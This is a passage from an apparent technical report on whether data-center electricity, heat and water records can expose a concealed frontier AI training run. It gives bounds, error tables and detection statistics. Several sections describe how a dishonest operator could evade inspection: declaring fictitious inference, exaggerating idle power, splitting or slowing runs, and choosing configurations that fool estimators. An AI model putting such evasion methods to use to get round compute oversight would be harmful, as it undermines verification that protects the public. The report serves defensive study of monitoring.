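β = 1.30 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 1.12 × 10¹⁸ = 1.16.

Even a perfect meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's full 16-bit capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

For any other share of declared work, h, the general formula is

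β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and γ × (1 − h).

Here s is the uncertainty in the energy used by a declared operation divided by the energy used by a hidden one, or (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14. The overhead term, b, is 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) = 0.26. The last term, γ, is the hidden format's peak speed divided by the declared format's, which is 2 here.

| Declared work, as a share of capacity | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
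|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42 percent | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80 percent | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 percent | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

An operator that declares little work has plenty of chip time for undeclared work but little spare energy, while one that declares a lot has ample spare energy but no chip time left. An honest operator that kept its chips almost fully occupied would therefore be easier to clear than one whose chips sat idle half the time.

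The calculation may overstate how much work an operator could hide. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use the least possible energy at the same time, and no real schedule may achieve that. It also uses the chip's advertised speeds, and with the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues actually reached, β falls to 0.91. To find out how much an operator could hide in practice, they ran pairs of jobs on another A100. Both jobs in a pair did the same declared work and used nearly the same energy, but one also did as much hidden work as would fit within the energy the other used. The largest amount of hidden work that passed the test took 0.41 of the chip's capacity, while the declared work took only 0.216, so the chip did almost twice as many hidden operations as declared ones.

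The true limit for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is too large for an inspector to rely on the meter alone.

Hidden 8-bit work may not be the main worry, since Kimpson and colleagues do not consider 8-bit training a realistic way to build a frontier model. If the hidden work has to be 16-bit, each operation uses at least 0.76 picojoules and runs no faster than the declared work, and β drops to 0.66. Newer chips raise β. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) found that the B200 it tested performed 4-bit operations four times as fast as 16-bit ones. Changing γ from 2 to 4, with everything else unchanged, would raise β from 1.16 to 1.56, before allowing for the lower energy use of a 4-bit operation.

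Filling some gaps in the measurements could also make β larger. The computing centre did not allow the researchers to set the clock, so the 16-bit range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules leaves out most of the effect of voltage. They tested only matrix multiplication as declared work, and they expect memory use to matter much more in jobs that do less arithmetic, as inference often does. The calculation also covers only a single chip. In a whole facility, the operator can also choose how to spread the declared work over thousands of chips, and nobody has yet worked out the formula for that case.

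### What further checks contribute

An inspector who knows more than the meter reading can reduce β considerably. Each row of the table also includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Re-execution shows what the declared work cost, at a known clock setting | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model work in the tests | 0.071 |
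| The chip was never in its cold idle state | 0.059 |

Re-execution removes the most uncertainty. Once the inspector has measured how much energy the declared work uses on trusted hardware, the operator can no longer pass off data that take little energy to process as data that take a lot. The uncertainty in the energy used per declared operation falls from 1.09 picojoules to the remaining difference between the inspector's chips and the operator's, which Kimpson and colleagues assume is 0.05 picojoules. In the example hour, the energy that the operator could save on the declared work falls from 514 kilojoules to 24. Most of the energy available for hidden computation then comes from the 148 kilojoules of overhead.

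The assumed difference of 0.05 picojoules is a little more than the difference found between A100s. If the inspector had to use another manufacturer's chips and the difference were 0.2 picojoules, β would be 0.54.

Re-execution also depends on knowing the clock setting. If the inspector runs the work at one voltage and the operator ran it at another, the energy use can differ by a factor of about 1.5, which brings β back up to around 1 and removes almost all the benefit. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that chips could report their clock in a form the operator cannot forge, that facilities could lock the clock by policy, or that an antenna beside the rack could detect the clock signal. None of these methods is ready to deploy yet.

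This is a serious problem for an inspector who arrives months later. The program and the data may still exist in January and run exactly as they did in May, but the only record of the clock setting in May is in the operator's logs. Without a trustworthy record from the time, the inspector would have to assume the setting most favourable to a cheat.

The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work was useful. The figure of 0.51 picojoules is for multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing. Kimpson and colleagues also measured one layer of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, processing real text in mostly 8-bit arithmetic. It used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy allows only a fifth as many operations. They tested just two versions of that layer, and an operator might find useful work that takes less energy per operation. The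 0.071 figure is therefore an estimate of what a realistic cheat could hide, and the measurements do not rule out a larger amount.

The final step removes the cold idle state from the range of possible overheads, on the grounds that a chip busy with declared work never cools down completely. That narrows the band from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. About 70 percent of the remaining β of 0.059 comes from overhead, and a trustworthy direct measurement of overhead would cut β to about 0.030. Once re-execution has established how much energy the declared work uses, measuring idle power helps more than further refining the estimate of energy per operation.

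### How accurate are estimates for ordinary training runs?

Other researchers have reported much better results from power readings, because nobody was trying to disguise the runs they tested. Enskat and Wiesner carried out almost 3,000 training runs on six models of chip and plotted power against utilisation. A straight line fitted to the results for each model of chip predicted power with an average error of about 10 percent. Fitting separate lines for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1 percent, close to the variation between repeats of the same run.

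An inspector needs the reverse calculation, from power to computation, which makes percentage errors larger. On the A100, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts. If a chip draws 307 watts at 28 percent utilisation, a 1 percent error in power, or 3 watts, shifts the utilisation estimate by 0.7 points, which is 2 to 3 percent of the work done. An 11 percent error, the average for an A100 when the number format and batch size are unknown, shifts it by 7.5 points, or more than a quarter of the work. Percentage errors grow because much of the power is overhead, so an error in total power is a larger percentage of the power used for arithmetic.

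Inference is harder. Fadel Argerich and colleagues predicted the power use of 42 language models on chips that were new to their software, using only public specifications. The median error was up to 3.4 percent when the chips processed a large batch of requests and up to 13.5 percent when requests arrived at irregular times, as they do in a live service.

*Estimating LLM training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* attempts the inspector's calculation on a single-board computer. The researcher calibrated a formula on some small training runs, then used it to estimate the number of operations in others from the computer's power and memory activity. The average error was 4.5 percent. But when the researcher repeated the test with 200 random divisions of the runs into calibration and test sets, at least one of the seven estimates was off by more than 10 percent in 59 percent of the divisions.

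In 2026 the same researcher moved to two V100s, a type of GPU that developers once used to train leading models. The experiment ran a language-model training program in 88 configurations, ten times each. The configurations differed in the size and shape of the model and in how much text it processed at once. The researcher used two thirds of the configurations for calibration and the rest for testing, again splitting them at random 200 times. The results for undisguised runs were as follows.

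| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula using power, memory activity and traffic between the chips | 15.1 percent |
| Formula using power alone | 12.9 percent |
| Small neural network using all three measurements | 10.4 percent |

Power alone did better than the formula with all three measurements, which is encouraging for inspectors because a power meter is far easier to install than equipment that monitors memory or the links between chips. The result may not hold for large clusters, where communication between thousands of chips takes up more of the time and energy.

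The researcher then acted as a dishonest operator and tried to make the runs look smaller. The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25 percent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 percent too low. With an error that large, a run of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would look like one of 10²⁴, the level above which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on honest runs but the easiest to fool. A determined government might find better disguises, because one person designed both the estimators and the disguises in a limited time and ruled out any disguise that more than doubled the chip time.

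These errors and β measure different things. A median error of 10.4 percent means that the estimates for half of a set of ordinary runs were within 10.4 percent of the truth. The estimates for the other half can be much further off. β is the most that an operator could hide if it chose every detail to its own advantage. The error is also a share of the run's actual size, while β is a share of what the chip could have done. β could be large even at a facility where the errors were small on every honest job.

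An operator that wants to cheat can try many configurations in private, find one that the estimator gets badly wrong, and use it for the whole hidden run. The 59 percent figure from the single-board computer shows how easily such a case can turn up even when nobody is looking for it. Because the operator can select for large errors, an inspector cannot put 10.4 percent into the nuclear formula of 3.29 standard deviations, which assumes that errors occur by chance.

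An inspector can still use estimates based on typical work to decide which months to examine first. If most of a facility's declared jobs match their energy use to within 10 percent but one month is off by 40 percent, the inspector has reason to ask about that month, though the operator may have a good explanation. To rule out hidden training, the inspector needs a bound like β, which becomes small only with a trustworthy record of how the chips were running at the time.

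## How large a gap would a concealed training run leave?

A data center that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips would use about 91 gigawatt-hours, roughly 1 percent of that total. How much of the run's energy looks unexplained afterwards depends on what the operator says the chips were doing, and one kind of lie leaves almost none of it unexplained.

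### From FLOP to gigawatt-hours

The energy of a run follows from its size and three facts about the chips:

energy = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × power per chip.

At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs 396 trillion operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take 253 billion chip-seconds, or 70.2 million chip-hours. The H100 server that Vercellino and colleagues cite drew at most a little over 1 kilowatt per chip while training. Adding a quarter for cooling and conversion losses brings that to about 1.3 kilowatts, which gives

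70.2 million chip-hours × 1.3 kilowatts = 91 gigawatt-hours.

This works out at 3.3 picojoules per operation, several times what the chip alone uses at peak speed, because it includes the energy used while the chip is waiting and by everything around it. Utilisation is the least certain input. The same run would take 122 gigawatt-hours at 30 percent utilisation and 73 at 50 percent, if the chips drew the same power in each case.

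A 1-gigawatt site can run about 769,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. The last column of the table shows how long a run would take using all of them.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Energy | Share of the site's year | Time on the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9.1 megawatt-hours | 0.0001 percent | 33 seconds |
| 10²³ | 91 megawatt-hours | 0.001 percent | 5.5 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 913 megawatt-hours | 0.01 percent | 55 minutes |
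| 10²⁵ | 9.1 gigawatt-hours | 0.1 percent | 9 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 91 gigawatt-hours | 1 percent | 3.8 days |
| 10²⁷ | 913 gigawatt-hours | 10 percent | 38 days |

### The same run on chips in use in 2026

The H100 dates from 2022, and the largest sites now run mostly on newer chips. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one H100. A site's power divided by its H100-equivalents can replace the 1.3 kilowatts in the formula.

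The power estimates come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). They cover IT power, meaning the power the computing hardware can draw. Epoch AI multiplies them by 1.2 to 1.4 to get the power of the whole facility, and the table uses 1.3 throughout. The H100 figure in the first row also uses this multiplier, starting from the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts.

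| Hardware | IT power | H100-equivalents | Energy for 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of a 1-gigawatt year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, at its rated power | 10.2 kilowatts | 8 | 116 gigawatt-hours | 1.3 percent |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 megawatts | 1.0 million | 75 gigawatt-hours | 0.9 percent |
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | 1.1 million | 78 gigawatt-hours | 0.9 percent |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 megawatts | 0.82 million | 115 gigawatt-hours | 1.3 percent |

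Abilene and Colossus 2 use newer Nvidia chips, which would use about a third less energy for the run than H100s. New Carlisle's Amazon-designed chips show no saving. All four results are probably too high, since servers seldom draw their full rated power. They are also rough, because the power figures are for November 2026, while Epoch AI's capacity figures for the three sites are for dates between June and November. In addition, Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time.

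One percent of a gigawatt-year is still a fair estimate of the energy a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would use on 2026 hardware. An operator who trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic could use less.

### Heat and water

Spread over 90 days, the run's 91 gigawatt-hours add 42 megawatts of heat. If the site's coolant warms by 10 °C during the run, the same flow would warm by about 9.6 °C without it, a difference of 0.4 °C in the heat record.

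If cooling towers removed all this heat by evaporation, they would evaporate 135 million litres of water. At 1.3 to 2.2 litres of fresh water per kilowatt-hour, they would draw 120 to 200 million litres from the supply. At the same rates, the whole site would draw 11 to 19 billion litres a year. The difference between those two annual figures, 8 billion litres, is about 40 times the most water the run could have used.

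Small sites may have no water record. Koopmanschap and Barten report that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and that manufacturers' standard designs for 1-megawatt facilities use air-cooled chillers.

### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training of that size would use nine hours of the 1-gigawatt site's electricity. Outsiders already struggle to tell which models have exceeded this threshold. Epoch AI found that developers had published too little about several models for a direct estimate of training compute, so it used benchmark scores to identify likely candidates. A US executive order temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Kimpson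 and colleagues. California adopted the same figure in its 2025 law on frontier models.

Thresholds in treaty proposals vary more widely. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four name one. The strictest, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵. Two other proposals, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, set the ban at 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵. The smallest forbidden run could therefore take a tenth of the example site's annual electricity under the most lenient proposals and a ten-thousandth under the strictest. Forbidden post-training could take as little as the site uses in five and a half minutes.

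Miotti and Aguirre also propose speed caps of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The example site's H100s have a combined peak of 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so if these caps apply to a whole site, its installed capacity alone exceeds both. An inspector could establish that by counting chips, without energy records.

### The largest runs so far

The largest known runs have reached the top of the treaty range. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that training GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, took nearly 10²⁷. On H100s, the GPT-4 run would use 19 gigawatt-hours and the GPT-6 Astra run about 900. Bhatia's figure for GPT-3.5, a version of which became the first ChatGPT, is 2.6 × 10²⁴, so the strictest proposal would have banned a model from 2022.

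GPT-6 Astra also shows how much of a site such a run occupies. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. By Nvidia's specifications, each has about two and a half times an H100's peak 16-bit speed. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 of them would need about 117 days for 10²⁷ operations. They would draw around 270 megawatts at Abilene's power per H100-equivalent. A 1-gigawatt site could therefore host a run of record size and have more than 700 megawatts left for declared work.

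A concealed training run the size of GPT-4's would now use only a small share of the largest data centers' monthly compute. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month. The formula above gives 18, roughly in agreement, using Epoch AI's figure of 370,000 H100-equivalents and 40 percent utilisation. Lee expects another Microsoft site, in Wisconsin, to be capable of more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

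### What the operator declares in place of the run

The gap that matters to an inspector is the energy the site actually used minus the energy that its declared work and declared idle time would account for. This is at most the run's whole energy, which is the gap used so far. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s needs about 32,500 chips, or 4 percent of those at the site.

Suppose first that the run adds to the declared load. The operator reports everything else truthfully but leaves these 32,500 chips out of the declaration, or says they were switched off. All 91 gigawatt-hours are unaccounted for, and genuine meters will show that the site used 1 percent more electricity than its declared work explains.

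An operator is more likely to admit that the chips exist and say they sat idle, since an inspector can count them. The declaration then already covers the power that idle chips and their servers draw, and what is left to explain is

gap = chip-hours × (power at work − power when idle).

If an idle H100 and its share of the server and cooling drew 0.4 kilowatts (an assumed figure), the gap would be 70.2 million chip-hours × 0.9 kilowatts, or 63 gigawatt-hours, which is 0.7 percent of the site's annual energy use. The operator would benefit from exaggerating the idle draw. If the inspector accepted 0.6 kilowatts, the gap would shrink to 49 gigawatt-hours. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would have operators switch off any hardware whose use nobody can verify. Under that rule there would be no idle draw to subtract, so the gap would again equal all the energy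 used by work on those chips.

The energy gap can disappear if the operator declares invented work in place of the training run. For example, the operator could falsely declare that the 32,500 chips served users for those 90 days. If inference would also have drawn 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the declared work accounts for exactly the energy that the training used. If inference would have drawn only 1.1 kilowatts per chip, 14 gigawatt-hours remain unexplained, or 0.16 percent of the year's energy. The operator can remove that gap too by declaring somewhat more inference or by claiming that it ran inefficiently.

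| What the operator says about the chips | Unexplained energy | Share of the site's year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that they were switched off | 91 gigawatt-hours | 1.0 percent |
| They were idle, drawing 0.4 kilowatts each | 63 gigawatt-hours | 0.7 percent |
| They ran inference, drawing 1.1 kilowatts each | 14 gigawatt-hours | 0.16 percent |
| They ran inference, drawing 1.3 kilowatts each | None | 0 |

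The last of these lies leaves a large gap because the declared computation never took place. A language model performs about two operations per parameter (an internal number set during training) for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 10 percent utilisation, 70.2 million chip-hours would have processed 125 trillion tokens of input and output. There should be users who sent the requests behind those tokens, network traffic that carried them and bills for the service, none of which an electricity meter records.

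Chip-hours are a better unit than kilowatt-hours for such a case. The site has 6.7 billion chip-hours in a year, and the run uses 1 percent of them. Under the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose, an inspector would have to verify about 99 percent of the site's chip-hours to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 99.99 percent to rule out one of 10²⁴. The inspector would need to verify slightly more than that in practice, because a hidden run might be more efficient than assumed. At 50 percent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 0.8 percent of the year's chip-hours.

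Random sampling reduces how much of the operator's log an inspector has to check. If 1 percent of the chip-hours in the log are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one false one about 95 percent of the time. For the same chance of catching a concealed 10²⁴ FLOP run, the inspector would have to draw about 29,000. Both numbers assume that re-execution exposes every false entry in the sample, which is optimistic for work done months earlier.

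### Shorter balance periods

The same run can make up a larger share of the site's energy use over a balance period shorter than a year, because the site uses less energy in total. The table shows the run's share when its 91 gigawatt-hours add to the declared load, for balance periods that fall entirely within the run or entirely contain it.

| Length of the run | Extra power | Share of a year | Share of 30 days | Share of one day |
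|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 days | 1,000 megawatts | 1 percent | 13 percent | 100 percent |
| 30 days | 127 megawatts | 1 percent | 13 percent | 13 percent |
| 90 days | 42 megawatts | 1 percent | 4 percent | 4 percent |
| 365 days | 10 megawatts | 1 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent |

Shortening the balance period raises the run's share of the site's energy only until the period is as short as the run. After that, the share stays at the run's power divided by the site's power. The share can also fall if the run is split between calendar months. A 30-day run that starts in the middle of one month and ends in the middle of the next makes up about 6 percent of each month's energy, compared with 13 percent if it fell within a single month.

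An operator with time to spare would therefore train slowly on few chips. According to Epoch AI, however, a developer does worse by training for more than about nine months, because chips and methods improve so quickly that it would do better to start later on newer hardware. GPT-4's training run took 90 to 100 days, by Lee's account. Over nine months, the example run would draw 14 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the site's power. A government that cared more about secrecy than about having the best model might accept a longer run.

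Checking a smaller area, like checking a shorter period, makes a concealed run a larger share of the total, and slowing the training down does less to hide the run from this check than from a shorter period. If the 32,500 chips are all in one 50-megawatt hall with its own meter, the 90-day run accounts for 85 percent of the power that hall draws. An operator could counter this by spreading the work over many halls, if the network between them is fast enough.

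### Larger and smaller sites

A concealed run's share of a site's annual electricity is inversely proportional to the site's size. These figures again assume H100s and a run that adds to the declared load.

| Average power of the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 1 percent | 10 percent | More than the site uses | More than the site uses |
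| 100 megawatts | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | More than the site uses |
| 1 gigawatt | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 2.7 gigawatts | 0.004 percent | 0.04 percent | 0.4 percent | 4 percent |

The site in the bottom row is about as large as Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, will be once it is complete in 2028. Epoch AI projects 2,263 megawatts of IT power there, which comes to about 2.7 gigawatts with cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. At the other end of the range, a 10-megawatt site couldn't complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year even if it did nothing else.

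Facilities much smaller than Wisconsin are still large enough to matter. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, it could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under three days. Horinger would need 38 days, so the run would be far more conspicuous in its records than in those of Colossus 2.

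A training run at a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, takes up a smaller share of the largest AI data center's capacity each year. Epoch AI finds that this capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that thresholds will also have to fall, because better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. But the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a secret run meant to match the best models would take up a larger share of the largest site each year if both trends continued.

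The operator can also split a run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that a government breaking an agreement would train in a highly distributed way, and mention groups of 5,000 chips as a possible unit. A 10²⁶ FLOP run shared equally among ten 1-gigawatt sites would add only 0.1 percent to each site's annual electricity use. Adding the ten balances together doesn't help, because the run's 91 gigawatt-hours are still 0.1 percent of the total.

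## How large must a hidden run be before measurement error stops masking it?

At a 1-gigawatt site, a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves at most 91 gigawatt-hours unexplained, about 1 percent of a year's electricity. To tell that gap from measurement error, an inspector has to compare the energy the site used with the energy the declared work should have taken. Good meters can measure the site's energy use to within about half a percent. The estimate for the declared work is much less certain, and this uncertainty largely determines how large a run can stay hidden.

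### Reconciling readings that disagree

Refineries and oil fields have more meters than they strictly need, and the readings never quite agree. Engineers there use a method called data reconciliation. They adjust every reading slightly until the whole set satisfies the plant's balances, and they adjust uncertain readings more than accurate ones. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015) gives water and steam networks as examples. The best set of adjustments is the one with the smallest

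sum of (adjustment ÷ standard deviation)²,

a rule known as weighted least squares. If even the smallest sum is too large to be chance, at least one reading is faulty.

Suppose a data center of about 140 megawatts is cooled entirely by cooling towers. For one month, the electricity meter shows 100 gigawatt-hours. The inspector calculates the electricity use implied by the other records and gets 75 gigawatt-hours from heat and 97 from water. All three figures should be the same, so the least-squares estimate is their weighted average, 97.5 gigawatt-hours, with each figure weighted by 1 ÷ (standard deviation)².

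| Record | Reading | Standard deviation | Adjustment | Adjustment ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| Heat | 75 | 1.5 | +22.5 | +15.0 |
| Water | 97 | 8 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The squares of the last column add up to 250. With three sound readings of one quantity, the sum would exceed 6.0 only 5 percent of the time, so something is wrong. The reconciled figure of 97.5 is too low because it includes the faulty reading.

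To find the faulty reading, the inspector leaves out each one in turn and checks whether the other two agree. By chance alone, those two would differ by more than 1.96 standard deviations only 5 percent of the time.

| Left out | Difference between the other two | Standard deviation of the difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 22 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Heat | 3 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| Water | 25 | 1.6 | 15.8 |

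The remaining two records agree only when the inspector leaves out the heat record, so the heat record is the faulty one. Without it, the reconciled total is 100.

The water record can show which of the other two is wrong here only because the error is so large. If the heat record implied 94 gigawatt-hours and the water record 101, the electricity and heat records would still be 3.8 standard deviations apart. The water record, however, would be compatible with either, so the inspector would know that one of those two was wrong but not which. A more accurate third reading would help. If the sub-meters added up to 100.4 gigawatt-hours after an allowance for conversion losses, with a standard deviation of 1, they would agree with the main meter and be 3.6 standard deviations from the heat record.

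Real plants have the same difficulty. *Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes an oil field off Norway where each well had one flow meter and two software estimates of its flow. In spring 2021, one of a well's estimates repeatedly dropped to zero while the well was producing. The statistical test identified the right well but also flagged its other, working sensors. The engineers needed an extra rule, based on knowing that the well was open, to single out the faulty estimate.

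Combining the records makes the estimate of the total only slightly more precise. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 0.50 gigawatt-hours for the electricity meter alone to 0.47 for all three records. The heat and water records are useful mainly for exposing a bad electricity reading.

### The smallest detectable run at a 1-gigawatt site

The detection formula from nuclear accounting gives a first estimate. If the site's electricity reading has a systematic error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent, then over a year

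σ = 0.005 × 8,760 = 44 gigawatt-hours.

For a 95 percent chance of detection at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a hidden run must use 3.29 × 44 = 144 gigawatt-hours, which is enough for 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. The inspector would have a 67 percent chance of detecting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

This estimate assumes that the inspector knows exactly how much energy the declared work needed. If the inspector's prediction of that energy has a 10 percent error shared across all the work, σ rises to 877 gigawatt-hours and the smallest detectable run rises to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would use a third of the site's annual electricity. The inspector would have about a 27 percent chance of detecting a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest known run.

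| Shared error in the prediction | σ, including 0.5 percent for the meter | Smallest detectable gap | Run on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 gigawatt-hours | 144 gigawatt-hours | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 percent | 98 | 322 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 percent | 266 | 877 | 9.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 percent | 440 | 1,448 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 percent | 877 | 2,886 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

In the bottom row, a perfect meter would reduce the smallest detectable gap by only about 4 gigawatt-hours, while halving the prediction error would halve it. Once the site has an ordinary working billing meter, an inspector with a limited budget should therefore spend it on better predictions.

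These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured such limits at a real site. They assume that the run adds to the declared load. If the operator says the chips were idle, the 1.6 × 10²⁶ in the top row becomes 2.3 × 10²⁶, and if the operator declares inference that never ran, there can be no gap to detect. The figures also assume that the prediction error is random, whereas the hidden-compute bound β allows for an operator who exploits it.

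### Predicting the energy of declared work

The simpler methods of predicting how much energy a known job will use are typically off by 10 percent. Enskat and Wiesner had about that error when they fitted one line for each chip model. *EnergAIzer* (2026) reports errors of 8 to 12 percent for the power used by complete AI workloads. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), a model of whole H100 servers was off by 11 percent on the workloads used to build it and 5.4 percent on others. Estimates based on the server's rated power were off by 42 percent.

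Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026) did better in *TokenJoule* by counting what the chip does in each step of a job. Their software calculates how many operations of each kind a job requires and how much data moves between one level of memory and the next, then multiplies each amount by a published figure for the energy used per unit. The average error was 3.0 percent for training and 6.8 percent for inference on machines with up to eight A100s, and 9.5 percent on another team's published inference measurements.

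The same work shows why a declaration has to include more than chip-hours. Among A100 runs of nearly equal length, the energy used per chip differed by a factor of up to 6.6. Text generation with small batches is especially hard to check because the chip multiplies numbers in fixed-size blocks and fills the unused part of each block with zeros, so it can perform up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the job needs. Without the batch sizes, an inspector cannot estimate this waste, and an operator could blame it for energy that went into something else.

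An average error of 10 percent per job doesn't necessarily mean an error of 10 percent in the year's total. If the errors are independent from job to job, they mostly cancel. For n jobs of equal size,

(error in the total)² = (shared error)² + (independent error)² ÷ n.

If each of 1,000 jobs had an independent error of 10 percent, the total would be off by only about 0.3 percent. If the jobs also shared a 3 percent error, the total would be off by about 3 percent, however many jobs there were. Published averages mix the two kinds of error. Karfakis and colleagues found that their software slightly underestimated training done with one popular programming library. At a site that used only this library, that error would recur in every job.

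The inspector therefore needs to know how much of the error is shared. The inspector could estimate this by re-executing a random sample of jobs and averaging the difference between predicted and measured energy. If the scatter between jobs is 10 percent, re-executing 100 jobs would give the shared error to within about 1 percent. This estimate assumes the chips run at the same clock setting as before, which is hard to establish months later.

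### Longer observation and recalibration

Watching for longer reduces only random error. The table assumes that the measured energy has a random error of 2 percent each day and a constant systematic error of 0.5 percent. It leaves out the error in predicting the declared work.

| Balance period | Smallest steady hidden load | Run completed within the period at that load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 68 megawatts | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
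| 30 days | 20 megawatts | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 year | 17 megawatts | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

Extending the period from a month to a year hardly reduces the smallest detectable load, and no period, however long, would bring it below 16 megawatts. But the amount of computation that fits below this limit grows almost in proportion to the length of the period. A shorter period can therefore detect smaller runs if the whole run falls within it. A 10²⁶ FLOP run spread over 90 days would draw 42 megawatts and show up in a monthly balance. Over nine months it would draw 14 megawatts, too little for any balance in the table to detect reliably.

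Data from the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee show that averaging does not remove a systematic error. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) compares a model of the cooling system with 47,186 readings from 2023. Averaging that many readings would make an independent random error about 217 times smaller. The model's temperature predictions were still off by 1.7 to 2.4 percent on average, in the same direction in all three cooling loops. The researchers deliberately used a specific heat of 3,500 joules per kilogram per degree for the coolant instead of the dataset's 3,709. An inspector who made that substitution by mistake would underestimate the heat in every reading by 5.6 percent, or about 490 gigawatt-hours a year at the 1-gigawatt site.

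Unsynchronised clocks in two logs can cause larger percentage errors over very short balance periods than over long ones. Magnis and Petit show that timing errors in readings make estimates of network losses less certain. If a site's load changes by 500 megawatts at the end of an hour and its electricity and heat logs are a minute apart, the balance is off by about 8 megawatt-hours, which is 0.8 percent of the hour's energy but only about 0.001 percent of a month's.

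Recalibration can make a systematic error more random. If technicians recalibrated the main meter every month, and each calibration left a new, independent error of 0.5 percent, σ for the year would fall from 44 to 12.6 gigawatt-hours. The smallest detectable run would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, again leaving out the prediction error. The gain is smaller if the technicians always use the same reference instrument. If that instrument is off by 0.2 percent, every calibration repeats the error, and this alone adds up to 17.5 gigawatt-hours a year.

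*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) calculates how recalibration affects σ for a model reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. Over 60 balance periods of five working days each, σ was 154 kg when systematic errors stayed constant and 20.8 kg when every measurement was recalibrated after each period.

### Running totals for slow runs

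A cumulative-sum test looks for a small load that persists for weeks. Each week the inspector calculates the residual, expressed here as the average unexplained power, and updates a running total:

new total = old total + this week's residual − allowance, or zero if the result is negative.

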